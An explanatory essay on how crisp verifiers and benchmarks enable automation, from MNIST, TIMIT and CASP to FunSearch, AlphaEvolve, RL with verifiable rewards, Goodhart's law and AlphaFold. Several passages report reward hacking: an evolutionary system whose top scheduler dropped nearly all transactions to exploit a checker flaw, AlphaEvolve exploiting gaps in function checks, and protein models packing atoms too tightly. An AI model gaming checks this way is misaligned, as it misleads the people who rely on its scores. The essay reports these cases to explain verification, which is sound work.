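# How problems become automatable once they get crisp verifiers and benchmarks

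## What makes a problem easy for a machine to check?

Automating a problem means building a machine that solves it with little or no human work. In several fields, automation sped up after researchers agreed on a mechanical way to check or score answers. This happened early in speech recognition, and later in protein structure prediction, formal mathematics and parts of chip design. Some AI researchers have concluded from such cases that machines will eventually solve any problem whose answers a machine can check. If they are right, anyone who wants to predict or speed up automation should ask which problems have a good check and which could have one.

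A *verifier*, or checker, is a procedure that takes a proposed answer and returns a verdict or a score. It may be a program or a person with a marking scheme. Kim uses the word this broadly in *Rethinking Verifiability*, but notes that it often refers more narrowly to a neural network that stands in for the true check. The *ground truth* is the correct answer, established independently of the system under test.

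A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, shared by everyone who works on a problem. In MNIST, a famous benchmark released in 1998, a program must identify the handwritten digit in a small grey image. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) divides such a benchmark into a learning problem, a standard dataset with separate training and test portions, a scoring rule and a public leaderboard. On the February 1999 MNIST leaderboard, reprinted in *fairness and machine learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2021), a simple linear method got 12 percent of the digits wrong and the best entry got 0.7 percent wrong. Current methods get about 0.13 percent wrong, and researchers regard the benchmark as solved.

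The score is a plain average. Write *f* for the program, *x* for an image, *y* for the digit it really shows, *D* for the test set, and ℓ for a rule that charges 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Then the score is

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \ell(f(x), y),$$

which is the share of test images that the program gets wrong. People usually want a different number, the share it would get wrong on images nobody has tried yet. For the first number to be a good estimate of the second, Freiesleben and Zezulka require that the test images played no part in building the program, that they are independent draws from the same source as the future images, and that there are enough of them.

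The requirement about the source is easy to break. In the data used to build MNIST, employees of the US Census Bureau had written the training digits and high-school students the test digits. MNIST mixes the two groups and divides the digits afresh, which fixed the estimate for those two kinds of writers. For a doctor's handwriting on a prescription, the MNIST score is only a *proxy*, a quantity that people measure because they cannot directly or cheaply measure what matters.

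*Formalization* means restating a question precisely enough for a program to check answers to it. For example, "Find a good route for the delivery van" becomes "put these twenty addresses in the order that gives the fewest kilometres". A program can score any answer to the second question, but the driver may still find the shortest route useless because it passes three schools at closing time. Engineers have standard terms for this distinction. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), for instance, separates "specification and validation", which define a system's purpose, from "verification", which assesses whether the system works as specified.

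The remaining terms come from AI. A *language model* is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and can use this skill to answer questions or write code. An *AI agent* is a system, usually built around a language model, that takes many steps towards a goal by itself, such as running programs or searching the web. *Reinforcement learning* is training a model by rewarding the attempts that score well, so it requires a way to score them. *Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody can check its work. TIME illustrates the difficulty of checking with a chief executive who asks a model how to maximise profits. She could probably tell if GPT-4, a model from 2023, gave her advice that would bankrupt the company, but a more capable system might propose a plan too complex for her to judge.

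### Three kinds of check

Some problems have rules that determine whether an answer is right. A finished Sudoku is valid if every row, column and box holds each digit once, and a short program can check this. Proof assistants such as Lean do the same for mathematics by checking every step of a proof written in a formal language. Nobody needs to know the answer in advance, so an exact checker works as well on a problem that has been open for a century as on a school exercise.

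In other fields, someone already has the answer and withholds it from the program. Biologists measure a protein's shape in the laboratory, a program predicts the shape from the protein's chemical sequence, and the check measures the gap between the two. This works only for proteins that someone has measured, and if the answers leak, a high score may reflect only memory. Competition mathematics problems with short final answers can be checked the same way. Kim points out that marking such an answer is trivial with the key but, without it, almost as hard as solving the problem. A model can therefore practise on thousands of old problems that have keys and then face a new one that has none, though how far the skill carries over is a separate question.

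A chip designer can judge a layout by a quantity that a program can compute or a simulator can estimate, such as the total length of wire connecting the components. Less wire is better, other things being equal. The designer has no rule that declares a layout correct and no hidden layout to compare it with. A score like this can rank any two layouts, but it doesn't show whether a much better one exists. It is also nearly always a proxy. The customer wants a chip that is fast, cheap and cool. Wire length affects all three but doesn't directly measure any of them.

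Real tasks often mix these. A programmer's test suite is exact about the cases it contains and blind to the rest.

### Wei's law and Karpathy's conditions

Some answers are easier to check than to find. In 2025, the AI researcher Jason Wei based a forecast on this old observation in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Wei begins with how widely tasks differ in the effort needed to do them and to check them. A Sudoku takes a long time to solve but only moments to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Some claims take far longer to test than to make. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in seconds, but finding out whether it benefits a general population would take years.

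According to "verifier's law", the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. "Proportional" cannot be meant literally, since verifiability has no unit, and the "law" is so far a conjecture based on the history of AI benchmarks. Wei defines "verifiable" by five properties, which are useful whether or not the law is true. The table applies them to a Sudoku and to a diet.

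| Property | A finished Sudoku | "This diet is healthy" |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good answer is | Yes. The rules settle it. | Only in part. One doctor looks at weight, another at heart attacks or length of life. |
| Speed: a check takes seconds | Yes, far less by computer. | No. A proper trial takes years. |
| Scalability: many checks can run at once | Yes. A computer can check millions of grids. | Hardly. Each diet needs its own volunteers. |
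| Low noise: the verdict tracks real quality | Yes. Valid grids pass and invalid ones fail. | No. Volunteers stray from the diet, and they differ in age, income and exercise. |
| Graded reward: one can rank answers from worse to better | No. A grid is right or wrong. | Up to a point. Blood pressure or years of life can rank two diets. |

People in the field use the property in the first row to separate *crisp* tasks, which have clear criteria that experts agree on, from *fuzzy* ones, which do not. The last row is the only one where the diet does better than the Sudoku, but this helps the diet little because each graded reading takes years. The Sudoku's failure there is easy to repair. Most AI benchmarks mark answers simply right or wrong, and Wei notes that averaging over many examples gives a smooth score, so a program that solves 60 puzzles in 100 ranks above one that solves 40. The five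 properties are therefore not equally important, since a failure on one may be easy to repair while a failure on another is fatal. Wei does not say how to weigh them. He says they matter because a neural network (a program that learns by adjusting many internal numbers) learns most when it can make many adjustments, each based on a clear signal.

Wei's list describes the check, while Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and one of the founders of OpenAI, has expressed a similar idea by describing the environment where the machine practises. In a passage reproduced by Willison (2025), he says the environment should be resettable, meaning that the machine can start a new attempt; efficient, meaning that it can make many attempts; and rewardable, meaning that an automated process can reward any particular attempt. The second and third requirements overlap with Wei's. Resettability is new, and it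 rules out some problems whose results are clear. For example, a company can measure how a merger affected its profits, but it can't undo the merger and try another.

Karpathy, as quoted in O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI*, also says that ordinary software automates what people can specify, while this newer kind automates what they can verify. To write a cat detector by hand, a programmer would have to spell out what a cat looks like, which nobody has managed to do well. Training one requires only photographs and labels saying which of them show cats. People then have to recognise a solution instead of describing it, but the article warns that verification might prove more difficult than training the models.

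### Making a problem easier to check

Whether a problem is easy to check depends partly on how much work somebody has done beforehand. The simplest case is an answer key. Once a teacher has solved the problem and written down the result, marking each answer takes almost no effort. Reading a program line by line to see whether it works is slow, but if someone has written test cases with good coverage, a computer can run them against any number of candidate programs. Research on a task can therefore widen the gap between checking and solving, which Wei regards as one of the most important facts about that gap. This preparation doesn't always make checking easy enough. For the request "name a Dutch soccer player", a list of famous ones helps, but a checker would still have to look up anyone missing from it.

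Kim divides the extra material a checker can use into *privileged information*, such as the true answer or a ready-made set of tests, and *auxiliary information*, which the system can produce itself. For example, a language model given only a written request for a program can write tests from the request and then look for code that passes them. In principle these tests add no information, because the request and the code already determine whether the code is correct, but they save a great deal of computation, which a checker with limited time may need. However, if the model has misread the request, the tests can be wrong in the same way as the code. An answer key from outside avoids this problem, but someone has to produce it.

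### Where shared benchmarks came from

Researchers were preparing such material for whole fields long before current AI. In the 1950s Bill Highleyman, who worked on recognising handwritten characters, set out many of the principles in his doctoral thesis and posted his data to other researchers. The practice took hold only in the 1980s, after AI researchers had promised more than they delivered and funders had become reluctant to support them. Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, proposed to overcome that reluctance with stricter evaluation. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, write that no other sort of programme could have got funding at the time, at least in America.

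The linguist Mark Liberman and the statistician David Donoho later described the arrangement as the "common task" method. Every team gets the same training data, and a neutral scorer then applies the same rule to each system's results on test data that its builders have not seen. Wayne brought in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to create and maintain the shared data. One of the first products was TIMIT, a speech collection from a 1986 DARPA programme, released as a prototype on CD-ROM in December 1988. It holds about five hours of recordings of 630 people each reading ten sentences, and it was already divided into training and test portions, as later benchmarks are.

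In the abstract of a 2011 talk at the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Liberman recalled that the scheme began as a guard against fraud but turned out to be very good for comparing methods quickly and helping newcomers enter the field. Kenneth Church, quoted by Barocas and colleagues, noticed that researchers who had at first objected to a test twice a year began to test themselves every hour. They were *hill-climbing*, which means repeatedly changing a system and keeping the changes that raise its score. *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* (Cieri, Liberman and colleagues, 2022) explains that the Linguistic Data Consortium opened in 1992 to supply shared data to the whole field because a shortage of it was holding research back. Church and Hestness remember that evaluation sections were unusual in papers in the early 1990s but usual ten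 years later.

The shared data also determined, without much discussion, which problem the field worked on. Most of TIMIT's speakers worked for Texas Instruments, 70 percent were men, and 578 of the 630 were white. A good score on TIMIT meant that a system worked well for people like these, and early speech recognisers did show marked racial and demographic biases.

Hourly testing raises a difficulty, since a test that researchers consult every hour is no longer quite unseen. According to statistical theory, they should keep the test data locked away. Moritz Hardt writes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) that machine-learning researchers put it on the internet instead, and that benchmarks worked anyway, for reasons nobody understood at the time. Some organisers were more careful. When the film-rental company Netflix offered a million dollars in 2006 for better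 predictions of its customers' ratings, it kept back about three million ratings. It used half of them for a public leaderboard during the contest, which lasted nearly three years, and the other half to decide the winner. No team saw its score on the second half until the end.

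## How does a checker let a machine search for answers?

The speech researchers who tested their systems every hour still had to think of each change themselves. If a program can propose the changes too, the cycle can run without people. The program proposes an answer, a checker scores it, and the program bases its next proposal on the best answers so far. The simplest kind of machine search keeps trying new answers without building on earlier ones.

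### Trying many times

Suppose that a language model solves a problem once in every 1,000 attempts, and that the attempts are independent. If *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

For *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 3,000, this comes to about 95 percent. The model still gets 999 attempts in 1,000 wrong, and a right answer is useful only if the checker recognises it.

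Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, tested repeated attempts on SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real faults in open-source software. The model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9 percent of the faults with one attempt at each and 56 percent with 250 attempts. The best single-attempt result by any system at the time was 43 percent. The 15.9 percent is an average across faults. The model could fix some nearly every time and others hardly ever, and even 250 attempts often failed on the second group. If every fault had had a 15.9 percent chance of being fixed on each attempt, 250 attempts would almost certainly have fixed them all.

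Independent attempts also waste whatever the earlier ones got right. Suppose a program needs four separate improvements, and the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding each one in any attempt. It will find all four at once about one time in a trillion. But if each improvement raises the score by itself, the search can find one, keep it, and look for the next. That takes about 2,100 attempts on average, since the improvements can come in any order. A checker that only accepts or rejects the finished program wouldn't allow this, because its result is the same for a program with three of the improvements as for one with none.

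### Evolving programs

Google DeepMind's FunSearch system put this into practice on the cap set problem, as described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023). In one version of the problem, the task is to choose as many points as possible from an eight-dimensional grid with three positions along each dimension (6,561 points in all), without any three lying on a line. Checking a set of points is easy, but there are far too many sets to try them all.

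The researchers wrote the checker and most of the solving program by hand. The program starts with no points and repeatedly adds the one with the highest priority that doesn't complete a line. They left only the rule for assigning priorities to the machine, and began with a trivial rule that gives every point the same priority. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The system draws two earlier rules from a database, favouring those that are short and score well.
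2. It shows them to a language model, worse one first, as versions 0 and 1, and asks for version 2.
3. The checker runs the program with the new rule and counts the points in the resulting set.
4. The system discards the rule if the program crashes, takes too long or produces an invalid set. Otherwise it adds the rule and its score to the database.

A search like this can get stuck when every rule in the database descends from one early success. FunSearch therefore keeps several separate populations of rules, called islands. Every four hours it clears the worse half of the islands and restarts each cleared island with the best rule from a surviving one.

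FunSearch found a set of 512 points, larger than any known before. It used about a million samples from the language model, and only 4 of 140 runs reached 512. At that rate, someone would need about 100 runs to have a 95 percent chance of reaching 512 at least once. The output was a short program rather than a list of points, so the researchers could see how the set was built. On a related problem, they noticed a symmetry in the program FunSearch had found, restricted the search to symmetric solutions, and got a better result.

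Romera-Paredes and colleagues thought the method worked best with a fast checker, a score that registers small improvements, and a program in which one crucial part can be left open. They excluded searching for mathematical proofs because they did not see how to score a partly correct proof.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, runs the same cycle with stronger models. FunSearch evolved a single function of up to 20 lines and needed millions of samples. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports that the newer system edits whole files of several hundred lines and needs only thousands of samples, so each check can take hours. The system also saves time by giving every candidate easy tests first and harder ones only to those that do well.

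AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, or grids of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen published a method that, applied twice, needs 49 multiplications of single numbers. AlphaEvolve's method needs 48 when the entries are complex numbers, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. The checker scored each candidate program by the fewest multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number from random starting points. It also rounded the numbers in each solution to the nearest whole or half, so that the final method could be exact rather than approximate.

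Novikov and colleagues tested whether building on earlier programs mattered by running a version of their system that showed the model the same starting program every time. This version did clearly worse on both matrix multiplication and a sphere-packing problem.

Wei remarks that AlphaEvolve can "overfit" to a single open problem without harm, because nobody needs the program to solve any other. But a rule for assigning jobs to computers in a data centre has to handle future jobs. Novikov and colleagues scored candidate rules in a simulator on past workloads, then tested the winner on recent workloads that the search had not used. Google put the rule into service, and it keeps an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing capacity from going to waste.

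### Designing the score

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on most of them and beat it on several. The researchers usually had it evolve programs that search for an answer, instead of programs that write one down. Each program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far. One slow, compute-heavy call to the language model can then set off millions of trials that each take little compute.

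The choice of score made a large difference. In one problem, the aim is to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another. The obvious score, the number that touch, doesn't improve until two cylinders meet. A score based on the distances between them improves as they get closer, and it led to a faster and more successful search.

Hints also helped. In one experiment, Georgiev and colleagues told AlphaEvolve only that a solution of a certain size was possible, not how to build it. The system immediately began to find much better solutions and eventually reached that size.

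Estimates of the human work involved vary. Georgiev and colleagues usually took no more than a few hours to set up a problem. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts work with AlphaEvolve, reports that they spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would lead it to valid solutions. Writing a score that rewards the right thing may take much longer than writing a quick first version.

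Companies now use the method on their own problems. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a review of the system's first year, lists applications from DNA sequencing to a circuit in Google's own chips. The company FM Logistic used AlphaEvolve to make its routes 10.4 percent more efficient than a solution that people had already optimised heavily. In July 2026 Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers (Beyer, 2026).

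### How much of the machinery is necessary?

Some later systems are much simpler. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes one that broke ten records for packing circles at a cost of $28. It is a single Python script with no database or islands, and it calls a language model once per round. It still keeps the best program so far and has an independent checker. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its open-source system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 problems.

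Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined 121 runs of four such systems. In a typical run, about 30 percent of the lines the model added were exact copies of lines it had deleted earlier. The researchers also took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and adjusted the numbers in them with an ordinary optimisation method, using only 24 evaluations each. In 13 of 15 cases, the adjusted program equalled or beat the best program from the whole run. The language model seems to contribute most when it changes a program's structure, and the later rounds are often an inefficient way to adjust numbers.

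Other researchers have tried to get more out of each official check. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an AI agent can write and run its own experiments before it submits a program for scoring. One task was to pack items of random sizes into as few bins as possible. The agent knew how the researchers generated the items but could not see the 100 sequences used for scoring, so it made its own to test on. With each of three language models, the system produced better programs than an otherwise identical version without experiments, both on the hidden sequences and on new ones. It also needed far fewer official checks to match that version's final quality.

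These systems are hard to rank because the order depends on how much search each one is allowed. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, ran three of them 40 times on each of five tasks. On a task about sending data cheaply between computing centres, the system that came last when judged on a single run came first when judged on the best of its 40 runs.

### Training on the verdicts

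None of these searches changes the language model. The user gets a better answer, but the model is no more likely to solve the next problem. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* uses the checker's results to make the model more likely to produce the kind of attempt that passed. Wei treats being able to check solutions as equivalent to being able to build this kind of training environment.

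In a common version, called group relative policy optimisation, the model makes several attempts at the same problem. The checker gives each attempt a reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The training program then works out how much better or worse each attempt did than the rest of its group. This number is the attempt's *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{s},$$

where *r*ᵢ is the attempt's reward, *r̄* is the group's mean reward and *s* is its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards are spread.

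Suppose 2 of 8 attempts pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each pass has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure has (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. The training program adjusts the model's internal numbers in proportion to these advantages, making the words in the two passing attempts more likely and the words in the six failures less likely. A rare success therefore has more influence than any one failure. The method is crude because it rewards every step of a passing attempt, including mistaken or useless ones.

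If all 8 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the group, however close one of the attempts came. The same happens if all 8 pass. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, repeated sampling can probably solve it with 3,000 attempts, but in training, about 124 of every 125 groups of 8 would contain no success and teach the model nothing.

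One remedy is partial credit. Suppose the checker runs ten tests, and one of eight attempts passes four of them while the others pass none. The rewards are 0.4 and seven zeros, and the advantages are about +2.65 and −0.38. The advantages would be the same if that attempt had passed all ten tests, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. Partial credit therefore gives the model something to learn from, but within this group, passing four tests counts as a full success. If a useless program could pass those four tests, the model will learn to write useless programs.

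Another remedy is to choose problems of suitable difficulty. When the model solves a problem a quarter of the time, about 90 percent of groups contain both passes and failures. Trainers can start with problems in that range and move to harder ones as the model improves. The model may then solve problems that once looked hopeless, if the easier ones taught it skills it needs.

### When the checker accepts wrong answers

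So far the checker has made no mistakes. Now suppose that it accepts every right answer but also 1 percent of wrong ones. In the first example, 3,000 attempts contain on average 3 right answers and 2,997 wrong ones. The checker accepts the 3 right answers and about 30 of the wrong ones, so only 3 in 33, or about 9 percent, of the accepted answers are right. In general, if *f* is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, the share of accepted answers that are right is

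$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}.$$

Thirty thousand attempts would give ten times as many accepted answers, but about 9 percent of them would still be right, because this formula does not depend on the number of attempts. A stricter checker that accepted only one wrong answer in 10,000 would raise that share to about 91 percent. Adding a second checker with the same 1 percent error rate as the first would have the same effect, but only if the two made their mistakes independently.

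Searching longer can leave the user worse off. After one attempt at this problem, the checker has most likely rejected the answer, and the user knows the problem remains unsolved. After 500 attempts, it has almost certainly accepted an answer, and that answer has a 91 percent chance of being wrong. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the user would have done better not to search. For an easier problem, which the model gets right half the time, 99 percent of accepted answers are right. But the answers that longer searches add are mostly to hard problems, where false acceptances are most common.

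Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in programming. They let models try again until a program passed the tests in HumanEval, a benchmark of short exercises, then ran a much larger set of hidden tests on the programs that had passed. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the HumanEval tests but failed the hidden ones. Even with unlimited attempts, some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger model. When the researchers penalized wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free, and sometimes it was zero. As they note, a proof checker avoids this problem because it doesn't accept wrong proofs.

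The 1 percent in the calculation treats the checker's mistakes as random, but many are systematic. Once a search finds a program that scores higher because of a mistake in the checker, it keeps that program and builds on it like any other improvement. Oved and colleagues saw this on a task where programs had to schedule 100 database transactions to finish as early as possible. The checker made sure that no transaction appeared twice, but not that all 100 appeared. One system's best program scheduled only one transaction and scored about four times as high as any earlier result. Only 2 of that system's 40 runs found the trick, so someone who ran it once would probably have missed it. Another system's best program dropped about 45 transactions from one of its three workloads, and the only system whose best program scheduled every transaction came last.

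This is *reward hacking*, which means raising the score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Some of the mathematical problems that Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve require a function to be positive everywhere, but a program can test the function only at selected points. AlphaEvolve also exploited gaps of this kind. In evolutionary search, a hack spoils one result, which a person may notice. In reinforcement learning, it also changes the model. If one attempt in a group of 8 passes by cheating and the rest fail, the cheat has an advantage of +2.65, and the model becomes more likely to cheat on the next problem.

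A held-out test, which is not used during the search, can reveal some of these failures. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs that had evolved against the public tests of a programming contest and scored them again on the contest's private tests. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30 percent of the problems. On one problem, a system improved its public score while its private result fell by 1,610 rating points. But a held-out test doesn't help if it shares the flaw that the search exploited. Hidden workloads would not have caught the scheduler that skipped 99 transactions, because the same check would have passed it there too.

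### Goodhart's law

The general principle is Goodhart's law, an adage usually put as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The simplest explanation is statistical. Suppose that a score equals true quality plus a random error. The answer with the highest score out of thousands is probably good, but it has probably also been lucky. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that if quality and error both follow a bell curve, true quality rises by only a fixed share of any rise in the score:

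$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}.$$

Here Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If quality and error have equal variance, half of the apparent gain is real. Under these assumptions, more search improves true quality by less than the apparent gain but never reduces it. True quality can fall only if the error behaves differently, for example if it becomes much larger among unusual answers.

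Gao and colleagues tested whether it does fall. They studied *reward models*, neural networks that learn from human comparisons to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers use them to train chatbots on tasks that no program can check exactly. Asking people about every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used one large reward model in place of human judgement. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models on those labels. They then searched for answers that the proxies scored highly, taking the best of *n* answers in one set of experiments and using reinforcement learning in the other.

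With both methods the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. For best-of-*n* search, the gold score fitted the formula

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),$$

where *d* measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the model would normally write. Technically, it is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two. The constant α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly further search works against it. The score peaks at *d* = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues worked out the formula from searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data allowed more search before the decline.

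Some newer methods train a chatbot directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods overoptimise too. Their results fit the formula that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

Gao and colleagues could not find an equally clear rule for the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since proposed one and tested it with a much larger gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain is roughly proportional to

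$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}},$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and *K* is the KL divergence that the search may use up. Once *K* passes log *M*, apart from constants, further search brings no gain and may do harm. For best-of-*n* search, *K* is itself close to log *n*, so the number of answers that one can usefully choose among grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. The gain grows far more slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log *M*, which raises the achievable gain by only about 41 percent.

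## How did a blind contest open protein structure prediction to machine learning?

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. A cell joins them in the order that a gene specifies, and the chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein can do, such as carry oxygen or digest milk. In the 1960s the biochemist Christian Anfinsen found that an unravelled protein could fold again by itself in a test tube, and concluded that the sequence of amino acids determines the shape. If he was right, a program should be able to work out the shape from the sequence.

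A program cannot feasibly find a protein's shape by trying every possibility. If each of the 100 amino acids in a short protein could take only three positions, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes. Biologists also had no good automatic way to check a proposed shape. Programs could score candidates by energy, since a protein usually settles into a shape with very low energy, but the scores were only estimates, and wrong shapes often scored better than the right one. The dependable check was to measure the protein in a laboratory, which could take months or years.

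### A contest with unpublished answers

By the early 1990s researchers had published many prediction methods, but they had mostly tested them on proteins whose shapes they already knew, which made it easy to tune a method to the answers, even unintentionally. In 1994 the biologist John Moult and his colleagues therefore started CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, which has run every two years since. It resembles the common task method in speech research, except that a speech team could in theory have obtained the hidden test data. CASP is a *blind test*, in which predictors cannot know the answers beforehand because the laboratories have not yet published them and often have not finished measuring them.

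CASP (2026) sets out the procedure for its 17th round. Laboratories tell the organisers about structures they are close to solving. The organisers release the sequences over the spring and summer, and teams send in predicted structures. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the laboratory measurements. Assessors may not compete in the part of the contest they judge, and a team that doesn't describe its method can't give a talk at the closing conference.

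The contest is large for one that depends on volunteers. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026), the organisers' overview of the 2024 round, reports 101 targets from 56 laboratory groups and more than 128,000 submissions from 110 research groups. But about 100 targets every two years are far too few for training a neural network or for the kind of hill-climbing that speech researchers did every hour. Between rounds, teams practise on structures that laboratories have already published.

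### Scoring a shape

Since 1998 CASP's best-known score has been GDT_TS, short for "global distance test, total score". A program lays the predicted shape over the measured one and compares the position of one atom, the alpha carbon, in each amino acid. Biologists call an amino acid in a chain a *residue*, and they measure these distances in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre. Neighbouring alpha carbons are about 3.8 Å apart. If *P*ₖ is the largest percentage of residues that any overlay can bring within *k* ångströms of their measured positions, then

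$$\text{GDT\_TS}=\frac{P_1+P_2+P_4+P_8}{4}.$$

Suppose a model has 60 percent of its residues within 1 Å, 80 percent within 2 Å, 90 percent within 4 Å and 98 percent within 8 Å. Its score is (60 + 80 + 90 + 98)/4 = 82. As a rough guide, a random structure scores about 20, a model with the right overall shape about 50, and one as good as a laboratory measurement about 90.

An older measure, the root-mean-square deviation, squares each residue's error, averages the squares and takes the square root, so one bad region can give a mostly accurate model a poor score. If a model of a 100-residue protein places 95 residues 0.9 Å from where they belong and a loose end of five residues 20 Å out of place, its deviation is about 4.6 Å, the same as for a model that gets every residue wrong by 4.6 Å. GDT_TS gives the first model 95 and the second 25. Teams could therefore see when they had got most of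 a protein right, which mattered because for many years nobody got a hard protein entirely right.

Some models scored higher by packing residues closer together than real atoms can be, a mild form of reward hacking. In 2008 CASP added a variant of the score that subtracts a penalty for such crowding.

### From slow progress to AlphaFold

According to Kryshtafovych and colleagues, the main question in the early rounds was whether the methods were of any use at all. Predictors did best when a target had a close relative of known shape, called a template, to copy and adjust. On the hardest targets, which had no template, the best team's median GDT_TS was about 40 or lower in every round from 2006 to 2016, even though by then the contest had been using blind tests and a good score for 22 years.

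Researchers had begun to make progress, though, on one part of the problem, predicting which residues touch. When two residues touch, a mutation in one often makes a matching mutation in the other useful, so across related proteins the two tend to change together. Around 2010 researchers found statistical methods that could separate these direct links from indirect ones. CASP scored contact predictions as a separate category, and the share of the best team's predicted contacts that were real rose from 27 percent in 2014 to 47 percent in 2016 and 70 percent in 2018.

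DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, first entered in 2018. Its program AlphaFold used a neural network to predict the distances between residues, rather than just which residues touch, and then adjusted the chain to fit those distances. It scored nearly 60 on the hardest targets. By another measure of similarity, it produced good models for 24 of the 43 hardest protein regions, while the next best team did so for 14.

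DeepMind then redesigned most of the system. In 2020 the new version, AlphaFold 2, had a median GDT_TS of 92.4 over all targets and 87 on the hardest. Its median error along the protein's backbone was about 1 Å, less than the width of an atom, while the next best team's was 2.8 Å. For this work, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker, who had designed new proteins by computer.

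### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2 does not try out shapes and score them, as the search programs in the previous section do. It goes from the sequence to a shape in one long calculation:

1. The program searches databases of more than two billion protein sequences for relatives of the target. It lines them up in a table so that each column holds the same position in different proteins. It also looks for templates.
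2. It sets up a second table with an entry for every pair of residues, where it stores what it has inferred about their relative positions.
3. Both tables pass through 48 layers of a neural network, which exchange information between them. Columns that change together suggest residues that touch. The pairs also constrain one another: if A is 5 Å from B and B is 5 Å from C, then A can't be more than 10 Å from C.
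4. The last part of the network treats each residue as a loose piece. All the pieces start at the same point, and the network moves and turns them into place.
5. The program feeds the result back into the network, normally three times, and attaches to each residue an estimate of how accurate its position is.

DeepMind trained the network on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that has collected measured structures since 1971 and held about 170,000 of them in 2020. For each protein, the training program compared the predicted shape with the measured one and calculated how to adjust the network's internal numbers to reduce the error. This comparison gives much more information than the feedback in reinforcement learning, where a checker may return only a pass or a fail. The measured structure supplies a correction for every residue, so even a very bad prediction helps improve the network.

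To get more training data than the archive provided, the researchers then used a trained network to predict shapes for about 350,000 sequences without known structures. They kept the high-confidence parts of these predictions and trained a new network on a mixture of them and real measurements.

### What the contest contributed

Checking predictions against the measured shapes in the Protein Data Bank made training possible. This check met Wei's conditions of speed and scale, because a computer can make millions of such comparisons. Biologists built the archive for their own purposes, over half a century of laboratory work. CASP's check was slower and smaller, but nobody could have memorised the answers.

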